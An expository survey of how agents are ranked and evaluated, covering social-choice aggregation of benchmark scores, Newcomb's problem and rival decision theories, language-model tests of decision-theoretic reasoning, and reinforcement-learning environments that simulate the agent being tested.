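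Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a better way of counting votes cannot fully solve this. Suppose a benchmark has finitely many tasks and at least three agents, and a rule has to turn any possible set of task rankings into one overall ranking. It seems reasonable to require that P rank above Q overall if it beats Q on every task, and that their overall order depend only on how the two compare on each task, not on how a third agent does. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which one task determines the overall order whatever happens on the others.

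Averaging ranks violates the requirement about third agents. Suppose P beats Q on three tasks out of five. The maker of Q then enters a copy that finishes just behind Q on every task. P's ranks are now 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, and Q's are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Q moves into first place with an average rank of 1.6 against P's 1.8, although neither agent has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids Arrow's theorem, since scores contain more information, but it brings back the dispute over units and weights.

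Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids the dictator by using infinitely many environments. His rule is an ultrafilter, a list of the sets of environments that count as majorities. Agent P ranks above agent Q if the set of environments where P earns more is on the list. The size of the lead in each environment doesn't matter, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001.

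In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) give four conditions that the list of majorities must satisfy. The empty set is not a majority, adding environments to a majority leaves it a majority, and if a set is not a majority then the remaining environments are. The fourth, more surprising condition is that the overlap of any two majorities is also a majority. This rules out cycles. If P beats Q in one majority and Q beats R in another, then P beats R wherever the two overlap, so P must rank above R.

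On a finite benchmark, the same condition produces Arrow's dictator. In the table above, if tasks 1 and 3 form a majority and so do tasks 1 and 2, then task 1 must be a majority by itself. Repeatedly taking the overlap of majorities eventually leaves a single task if the number of tasks is finite, but the overlaps can stay infinite if there are infinitely many environments.

Alexander's comparisons contain no cycles, and a new agent never changes the order of the others. But nobody can carry the comparisons out, because mathematicians have proved that non-dictatorial ultrafilters exist but that it is impossible to exhibit one. No finite set of environments is a majority in such an ultrafilter, so the results of any benchmark that people could run would not affect the ranking. If P wins in every even-numbered environment and Q in every odd-numbered one, exactly one of those sets is a majority,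 but the conditions do not determine which. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of ultrafilter, just as a weighted ranking depends on the choice of weights. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different ultrafilters might measure different kinds of intelligence.

He also proves that combining two agents' strengths may bring no advantage in the ranking. An agent that acts like P or like Q, depending on what it has observed by the time their choices first differ, always ties with P or with Q. For example, a mail sorter that used machine A for print and machine B for handwriting would rank no higher than the better of the two, even though it would sort more letters correctly than either on mixed mail.

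The formal definition of an agent may also affect the rankings. Alexander and Pedersen looked for ways to convert agents and environments between frameworks that differ only in whether agents or environments can behave randomly. They found a condition that guarantees the same rankings after conversion, and proved that some pairs of frameworks cannot meet it. Rankings might still be preserved in another way for those pairs, so the result does not prove that they change.

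### Methods for finite benchmarks

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* introduced Nash averaging, which derives the weights from a game. One player chooses a mix of agents to get the highest score, and an opponent chooses a mix of tasks to keep it low. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most even weights. Each agent's rating is its average score on the opponent's mix of tasks.

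For the two mail sorters, the opponent can hold the score down to 0.5 with any share of printed mail from 0 to 3/7. The most even of these choices is 3/7, the share at which A and B tie. This doesn't help a bank that knows four fifths of its mail is printed, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* acknowledges that the method takes control away from the user.

Nash averaging offers some protection against copies. If the testers included the print task ten times, a plain average would put A ahead by 0.84 to 0.50, but under Nash averaging the copies would share the original weight of 3/7, and A and B would still tie. But this protection can fail when there are several equilibria. If the testers included the handwriting task ten times instead, the most even equilibrium would give print only 1/11 of the weight, and B would win by 0.50 to 0.26, just as in a plain average. Copying an agent doesn't affect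 the task weights. On the Atari results mentioned earlier, Nash averaging put humans level with the best programs.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found that this protection has serious drawbacks. When they applied Nash averaging to eight programs and 54 Atari games, four programs tied for first place and only four games had any weight. Adding a human and a random player removed one of those programs from the tie and left only one of the four games with any weight. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first on seven. The method put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, web shopping, and GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

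Nash averaging also needs scores that are comparable across environments. On the raw Atari results, it would put all the weight on a skiing game, just because that game's scores are below −10,000. Small changes in the data can change the equilibrium weights abruptly.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends the approach to games with more than two players. It rates each option by how much a player would expect to gain by switching to it from an equilibrium. These ratings always exist and are unique, and adding a copy of an option does not change them. In a two-player contest like the one between agents and tasks, they generalise Nash averaging, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the order. *Deviation Ratings* also notes that there is no general metric for judging rating methods, and that inventing one to measure a property such as clone invariance can be circular.

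Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Evaluators then choose a voting rule based on the properties they want. The table shows four of the nine rules that Lanctot and colleagues tested.

| Rule | Picks an agent that beats every other head to head | Unaffected by near-copies of agents | If two sets of tasks agree on a winner, so does the combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
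| Average rank (Borda) | no | no | yes |
| Most first places (plurality) | no | no | yes |
| Schulze | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

No rule that always names definite winners can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by giving each agent a probability instead. In the example with P, Q and R, each agent gets one third. Lanctot and colleagues recommend this rule. Like the others, it ignores the size of each win. It also counts copied tasks as extra votes, so the evaluator is again choosing the weights. Lanctot and colleagues defend this because it lets evaluators give important tasks more weight.

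On the Atari data, all nine rules put the program Rainbow first and kept seven of the eight programs in the same order relative to each other. The eighth, A3C, ranked anywhere from second to fifth. It was also the only program from a different family of methods, which Lanctot and colleagues suggest may be why its rank varied. One program is thin evidence, but the result fits the worry that rankings are least reliable when they compare agents with different designs.

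Evaluators can sometimes test a voting rule without considering which competitors it ranks first. Lanctot and colleagues used records of 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, and checked how well each rule predicted the results of games that weren't used to compute its ranking. Copeland's rule, which scores players on their head-to-head results, predicted better than Elo, the usual rating system for chess, while average rank did worse. This is a good reason to prefer Copeland's rule to Elo for predicting Diplomacy games, but a benchmark designer would still have to decide which tasks to count as voters.

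If all tasks rank the agents in the same order, dropping a task doesn't change the ranking, but a single task would have been enough to produce it. A benchmark shows more than one task would only if the tasks rank the agents differently, and then its ranking can depend on which tasks and agents the evaluators include. No two of the 54 Atari games rank the eight programs in the same order. Even so, when Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a random player, the voting rules kept the eight programs in almost the same order as before.

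## Newcomb's problem as a test of decision theories

Philosophers use Newcomb's problem to test decision procedures, the methods by which agents choose actions based on their beliefs and goals. In this problem, a predictor sets the rewards before the agent acts, according to what she expects the agent to do. Agents that follow causal decision theory reliably leave with far less money than agents that follow its main rival, evidential decision theory. Whether this counts against causal decision theory depends on whether both kinds of agent faced the same test.

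### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has now gone, and the agent knows all of this.

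Suppose that 100 agents take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is wrong about one agent in each group.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 get $1,000,000 each | 1 gets $0 | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 gets $1,001,000 | 99 get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers are much richer on average, but a two-boxer always gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer whose boxes have the same contents. Most of the dispute is about which comparison to make.

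One-boxers still average more than two-boxers when the predictor is much less accurate than this. If her accuracy is p, one-boxers average p × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. The first amount is larger whenever p is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

### What the theories recommend

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) names evidential and causal decision theory as the two most influential schools. Under both, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two theories differ in which probabilities they use.

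Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it is full, so this choice has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The money is already in box B or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the agent thinks box B is full with probability q, taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, whatever q is.

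The two theories rarely disagree in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass or fail the exam, and that studying is wasted effort in either case. Both theories reject this reasoning, because studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. They disagree only when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

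Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best results, taking into account everything that computes the function. A good predictor's mental model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, so the two reach the same answer, just as two working calculators agree on a sum. When the agent imagines its function giving a different answer, it imagines a different prediction as well, so it takes one box.

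In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz points out a gap in this account. To weigh an option it won't choose, the agent has to suppose that a function gives an output other than its actual one, which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate what would follow from such a supposition. Any report of how functional decision theory would do in a new problem therefore rests partly on an informal judgement about what the theory recommends.

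### "Why ain't you rich?"

Defenders of one-boxing ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Theories of rational choice are supposed to help agents get what they want, but followers of causal decision theory can expect to get $11,000, while one-boxers can expect $990,000.

Causal theorists, including David Lewis and James Joyce, reply that the two-boxers were offered less. Ninety-nine of the 100 two-boxers chose between $0 and $1,000, and took the $1,000. Ninety-nine of the one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. On this view, comparing the averages is like comparing two mail sorters after giving one nearly all the printed letters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists hold that one-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper.

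The comparison with mail sorters is imperfect because the full boxes were not handed out at random. The two-boxers got empty boxes because they were going to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever its reasons.

But being richer on average doesn't always show that a choice was good, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem illustrates. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer that only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers then average $11,000 and non-smokers $990,000, the same as two-boxers and one-boxers. But a smoker who gave up would still have the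 lesion, so they would only lose the $1,000.

Causal and functional decision theory both recommend smoking. Evidential decision theory in its simplest form recommends against it, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who has noticed her own craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, so their theory permits it too. Ellery Eells used a similar argument to conclude that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, in which case its followers would win no more money than followers of causal decision theory.

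An experimenter could avoid the misleading averages in the smoking lesion problem by assigning decision procedures to agents at random. The agents assigned to smoke would then do better by $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when the experimenter assigns the procedures. If she assigns them before the prediction, the one-boxers do better by $979,000. If she assigns them afterwards, both groups have the same share of full boxes, and the two-boxers do better by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use a related argument to distinguish the two problems. A causal decision theorist would gladly commit, before the prediction, to taking one box, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

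Someone designing an agent that others will predict should care about the early assignment, while someone advising an agent already in front of the boxes should care about the late one. A causal theorist can accept the results of both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and that taking both is still rational once the boxes are there.

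In 2019 the philosopher Ian Wells tried to turn the argument from riches against evidential decision theory. He described a problem in which, he argued, followers of that theory end up poorer than followers of causal decision theory despite having the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, replied that Wells had not produced such a problem. The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides disagree about what counts as an agent's opportunities. They might be the sums in the boxes at the moment of choice, or they might include everything the agent could have had by being predictable in a different way.

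Preston Greene's "success-first" approach also judges theories by how well their followers do. But Greene argues that the money evidential agents win in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not carry over to other cases. He wants a theory whose followers do well both in Newcomb problems and elsewhere. This is a reasonable standard for a designer, but it requires a list of problems, and the choice of problems can favour one theory over another.

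### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares try to narrow the list without favouring any decision theory. They count only problems that are fair by the standard described earlier, under which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to what the agent will do, whatever the agent's reasons. They report knowing of no fair problem in which functional decision theory systematically does worse than a rival theory.

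Their blackmail example shows how much this claim depends on who gets counted. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays her $1,000. Publication would hurt her too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory pay up when the letter arrives, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. Functional decision theory tells agents to refuse, which makes them poor targets. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay in 0.09% of cases, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. (If her error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more than paying, and functional decision theory would recommend paying.)

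Among agents who are holding the letter, however, the payers lose $1,000 each and the refusers lose $1,000,000 each. Schwarz considers it insane to refuse at that point. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory, but he does not think this makes the theory's advice correct. He argues that which theory does better depends on the environment, the measure of success and what the agents care about.

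Changing an agent's goals can have the same effect on its behaviour as changing its decision procedure. An agent that follows causal decision theory will refuse blackmail if it is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. In the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, each twin does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, while the other two theories recommend cooperating. Yet causal agents will also cooperate if they care enough about their twins. Schwarz says he would build a successful agent for a world like ours in this way. An evaluator who saw only that an agent cooperated or refused to pay could not tell which theory it followed.

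Schwarz also objects to the definition of fairness, because it does not specify what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, evidential decision theory will often do best. A causal theorist will reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz grants that on one reading, agents that follow functional decision theory do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT".

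An evaluator can check part of the definition without choosing between the theories, by requiring that agents that behave alike get the same score. Newcomb's problem passes this check if the predictor predicts any two such agents equally accurately. Some problems pass the check but still seem rigged.

### Problems built to defeat one theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* collects such cases aimed at timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that led to functional decision theory. Its first problem, "Discrimination", is plainly unfair. The predictor leaves box B empty if she detects that the agent runs timeless decision theory, and fills it for everyone else. Two agents that make the same choice then get different amounts because of how they made it, just as with the predictor who rewards only agents that choose alphabetically.

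In the next problem, the predictor simulates an agent that runs timeless decision theory and faces this same problem. She does this before the real agent arrives, and never examines the real agent. She puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box, and nothing if it takes both. Box A contains $1,000 as usual. She tells the real agent about this procedure, but not what the simulated agent chose.

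An agent that runs timeless decision theory reasons that the simulation will make the same choice it does, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that box B is therefore full, so it can safely take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Timeless decision theory, the theory being criticized, earns the least even though the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. The gap could be much larger, because the timeless agent would still leave box A behind if the predictor put almost $1,000,000 in it.

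Another problem in the collection has ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one. The predictor repeatedly simulates an agent that uses timeless decision theory and puts the money in the box that agent is least likely to choose, using the lowest number to break ties. The timeless agent can do no better than a 10% chance, which it gets by choosing at random. All the boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it. Adding more boxes could make the timeless agent's chance arbitrarily small.

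Defenders of the theory replied that these agents don't face the same problem. Everyone else knows they are not the simulated agent, but a timeless agent can't rule out that it is, and it has this disadvantage because of what it is, whatever it decides. The objection is good, but causal theorists say something very similar about Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers also face worse options because of the kind of agent they are.

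Suppose instead that the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a timeless one, and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. Each kind of agent has the same chance of being simulated. The table gives an agent's average winnings, given what its own theory and the rival theory recommend.

| | Rival takes one box | Rival takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory: one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
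| Own theory: both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

The timeless agent takes one box and receives $500,000, while the causal agent takes both and receives $501,000. But the causal agent would have received $1,000,000 if its theory had recommended one box, and the timeless agent would have received $1,000 if its theory had recommended two. So the causal agent scores higher even though its theory's recommendation costs it $499,000. Ranking the agents by their winnings shows which one received more, but not whether either did as well as it could have.

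A timeless agent might notice some trivial difference between itself and the simulation, such as a comment in its source code, and conclude that it is free to take both boxes. But agents that treated every such difference as important might also refuse to cooperate with near-copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. And each new version of the theory would have a matching problem in which the predictor simulated an agent using that version.

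Such cases don't need an elaborate predictor. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He values existing even if he is miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. Someone with the same father who follows causal decision theory declines and has a better life. Defenders could call this case unfair because the outcome depends on the father's choice as well as the son's, but the outcome of the dilemma between twins also depends on someone else's choice, and functional decision theory gets much of its appeal from cases like that one.

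### An agent that can predict its predictor

In a further problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent can do worse because it has more computing power. Gary Drescher described this version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can work out what the predictor has done. The agent sees that its choice cannot change what she did, so it takes both boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in full, but she can foresee that it will reason this way, so she leaves box B empty. A less powerful agent might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

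*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a mathematical version in which the agent and the predictor both choose by searching for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. The agent looks first for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act it finds a proof for. The predictor fills box B only if she can prove that the agent will take one box.

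If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor's conclusions are true, and therefore that box B is full if and only if the agent takes one box. It finds no proof of any way to get $1,001,000, but it proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor can prove this too, so it fills box B, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

If the agent and the predictor swap axioms, the agent can check every step of the predictor's search, but it can't prove that she reasons correctly. Whether she filled box B or left it empty, the agent can prove what taking both boxes yields ($1,001,000 or $1,000, respectively), and it takes both. The predictor proves that the agent will do this in either case, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A commenter points out that the agent's axioms give it no assurance that the predictor's are consistent, so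 taking both boxes may be the right response to what it knows.

The payoff in this problem depends partly on how an agent arrives at its choice. The predictor leaves the box empty for an agent that takes both boxes, which seems fair, but she also leaves it empty when she finds no proof either way. An agent that takes one box for reasons too long for her to check therefore gets nothing, while a simpler one-boxer gets $1,000,000. Excluding the problem for this reason would also mean excluding every predictor who finds some designs harder to predict than others, which probably includes every real one. The original version of Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty only because it doesn't specify which agents make up the 1% that the predictor gets wrong.

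### No theory wins every problem

If a problem can name a decision procedure, no procedure can be best in every problem, because a designer can always write one that pays every agent except those that follow that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and hold that doing worse on such a problem is little evidence about which theory is better for making decisions.

Banning names doesn't remove the difficulty, since the ten-box problem works against any theory. If the theory always picks the same box, the predictor puts the money in a different one, and a rival that picks that box does better. Each of Leike and Hutter's buddy environments similarly rewards a particular policy and punishes rivals that depart from it.

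An evaluator could not reliably enforce a ban on problems that simulate a particular theory, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program always makes the same choices as a given theory. A simulation could go undetected in a program that contains no reference to the theory. Banning all simulation would be too broad, because an accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem may well simulate the agent.

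The remaining option is to correct for the disadvantage by testing each theory against a copy of itself, as in the earlier case of Fiona and Carl. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way to do this, and they admit that their claims about fair problems still need a satisfactory formal definition of fairness. There is still no agreed definition. Requiring payoffs to depend only on behaviour would count the problem with the simulated timeless agent as fair, while requiring equal opportunities would revive the dispute over what an agent's opportunities are.

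We could instead ask which of these problems agents are likely to meet, as *Problematic Problems for TDT* does. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb-like problems common, because people constantly act on predictions of one another. Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's own problem practically never arises in worlds like ours, although he agrees that situations resembling the blackmail case and the twins' dilemma come up often. This disagreement is about the distribution of environments, and evidence could in principle reduce it. The evidence would then support a ranking of the theories for our world, but a different theory could rank first in another world.

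### Testing language models on Newcomb-like questions

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset in December 2024 that tests language models on such problems without deciding which theory is right. Its current form appears to be DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have answers that don't depend on which theory is correct. A capability question might ask what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend taking one box, and have no agreed answer. Epoch AI reports only accuracy on the capability questions, where random guessing scores 40%.

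This separation makes the dataset more neutral. A two-boxer and a one-boxer can mark the capability questions identically, whereas a benchmark that gave points for taking one box would assume that one-boxing is correct. The separation also means the dataset measures how well a model understands the theories but cannot rank them.

According to the summary of the 2024 results in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to take one box, as were models with higher scores on general tests. By August 2026, the capability questions had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of these questions correctly. The index leaves out the attitude questions.

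The link between capability and attitudes persisted in Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory (quoted in Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*). This trend could reflect what developers trained the models on as well as how well the models reason. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that reinforcement learning in that game alone shifted the stated views of the model Kimi K2.6 towards causal decision theory.

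The attitude score is also imprecise, because it measures agreement with evidential decision theory, and functional decision theory often recommends the same answer. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, reviewed those on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. After setting aside questions she considered poor measures of attitude, she found 13 on which the two theories agree. She found only one on which they clearly differ because the question names a theory, in this case evidential decision theory.

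One of the poor measures appears in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*. An AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent whose behavior fits causal decision theory better than evidential decision theory. Opus 4.7 was asked whether the assistant must warn her, and it answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily say the same.

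Kundu and colleagues looked at what models do instead of what they endorse. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason, as a causal theorist would, that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%. Each setting had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

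A model that uses evidential reasoning still has to decide what a similarity score means. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000, mutual defection pays each $1,000, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing. The score could be read as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating is worthwhile when the score is above 50.05%. If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worthwhile when the score is above 0.1%. Kundu and colleagues found that most models assumed the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed the opposite choice.

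Some models also cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise, so a model's cooperation in this test doesn't show that it can recognise when another agent's choice is linked to its own.

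## Test environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes test environments that can run a copy of the agent in an imagined situation and reward the real agent for what the copy does. These environments resemble the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who pays an agent according to what she expects it to do. Ordinary benchmarks respond only to what an agent has done. For example, a chess program's result depends on the moves it plays, not on moves it would have played in other positions. Tests that simulate the agent can rank agents differently than ordinary benchmarks do, so the designer of a general test has to decide whether to include them.

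### Extended environments

An ordinary environment computes its response from the history so far. An extended environment also takes the agent as an input, so it can work out what the agent would do after any history, including one that never happened. Rewinding an ordinary test and sending the agent down a second path would not give the same information, because the agent would remember the first path.

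Legg and Hutter's formula needs only an expected total reward for each agent in each environment, so Alexander and colleagues could reuse it:

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum now covers all computable extended environments that keep every computable agent's total reward between −1 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment's responses given the agent's program as input. By definition, the environment must respond identically to any two programs with the same policy, so the measure still doesn't depend on how an agent is built. Alexander and colleagues call the measure universal self-reflection intelligence. They argue that an agent can do well on average only if it considers its own hypothetical behaviour, since many rewards would otherwise seem random.

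Some of Alexander and colleagues' practical examples are less strict. One environment runs a copy of the agent with half the learning rate and rewards the agent for acting as the copy would, so two programs with the same policy but different internal settings could get different rewards. The software library they released with the first version of the paper also includes an environment that uses a debugger to count the agent's computing steps and rewards quick responses.

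### Identical behaviour with different scores

Suppose two mail sorters always choose the same bin as each other and never reject a letter. They differ only in what they would do immediately after rejecting one. No ordinary test can distinguish them, because that situation never arises. But Alexander and colleagues prove that an extended environment can give such agents different scores.

In their proof, the first agent always takes action a. The second does too, except that it would take action b again if it had started with b and received no reward. It never starts with b, so this history never occurs. Before the test begins, the environment runs a copy of the agent being tested on this history. It gives an initial reward of 1 if the copy chooses a and 0 if it doesn't, and all later rewards are 0. The first agent therefore scores 1 and the second scores 0, although they act identically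 in every situation they can reach.

To extend the result to the whole measure, Alexander and colleagues choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. They acknowledge that the machine is unreasonable. An environment that rewarded b instead would put the second agent ahead, so which agent ranks higher depends on the machine.

This violates the demand for equal scores for equal behaviour if behaviour means only what an agent could actually come to do. It does not if behaviour means an agent's whole policy, because the two agents' policies differ on a history that neither will meet. The environment is also unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since it rewards agents for what they would choose in a dilemma other than the one they face.

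### The Tempting Button

In the Tempting Button environment, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns, at random. It gets a reward of 1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. The environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history, but with a button added to the latest observation. The agent gets −1 if the copy pushes the button and 1 if it doesn't.

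An agent that always pushes the button averages a reward of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes it averages −0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. Yet whenever there is a button, pushing it earns 2 more than leaving it alone and doesn't reduce later rewards. The agent's situation is much like Newcomb's problem.

Alexander and colleagues tested Q-learning and three methods that use neural networks for 100,000 steps each. DQN is a version of Q-learning with a network in place of a table, while A2C and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a network to choose actions directly. All four did badly, averaging about −0.45 for Q-learning, −0.47 for DQN, −0.50 for A2C and −0.24 for PPO. If an agent and its copy each push a proportion p of buttons, the agent's average is 0.5 − p, so these scores correspond to pushing about 95%, 97%, 100% and 74% of buttons. The learners received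 clear evidence that pushing a button earns points, but nothing they did on turns without a button could show them why they were losing points.

Alexander and colleagues also devised a transformation called the reality check, which can be applied to any agent. Before acting, the transformed agent checks whether it would have taken every earlier action in its history. If so, it acts as the original would, and if not, it repeats its first action forever. A real history always passes the check, so only simulated copies ever get stuck repeating their first action, and the transformed agent behaves identically to the original in every ordinary environment.

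This can make an extended environment much easier to learn. In one example, the environment rewards the agent for doing what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. Eventually, a transformed copy finds an action in this altered history that it would not have taken, and freezes. From then on, the environment rewards the agent's first action and punishes all others, a pattern that an ordinary learner can easily discover.

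In a January 2022 version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues tested the transformation on 25 extended environments with equal weights. Like Legg and Veness, they also ran each environment with its rewards reversed.

| Agent | Tempting Button | 25 environments | 25 environments, with reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
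| PPO | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

PPO did best on the Tempting Button and worst on the full set, while A2C did the opposite. The transformation raised all four scores on the full set and moved DQN ahead of Q-learning, a change that no ordinary test could have detected. The transformation can't help with the Tempting Button, which alters only the latest observation, because the copy's past actions are the agent's real ones and so pass the check.

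The scores are weak evidence of self-reflection. A trivial agent scored 0.76, more than any of the four learners, by taking the first action that had never brought a punishment after the same observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their environments, and warn that the learners' scores partly reflect their default settings. They consider the reality check self-reflective because the agent reviews its own past actions. But it succeeds because it makes the copies more predictable, which needn't mean that the learner understands itself any better.

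Alexander and colleagues got similar results from a harder test, which combined the rule about ignoring rewards with the task of balancing a pole on a cart. In effect, the agent had two identical joysticks and lost points for using a different one than it would have used without past rewards. The reality check significantly improved both DQN and PPO over 10,000 rounds. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design environments that punish agents whose copies freeze. They consider such environments contrived, but concede that whether the reality check raises the overall measure depends on the reference machine.

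### What learners do when the environment knows their policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a narrower class of environments in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, where rewards and later events depend on both the agent's action and the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. They consider learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, the final policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the learner takes is at least as good as any alternative, given how the environment responds to that policy.

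In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full box contains 10, and taking both boxes adds 5. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both earns 5 more whatever p is, so it is the only ratifiable policy, and a learner that settles on it earns 5 per turn. But a policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so always taking one box would earn 10. A learner that stops exploring may settle on one box, because it no longer gathers evidence that taking both earns more.

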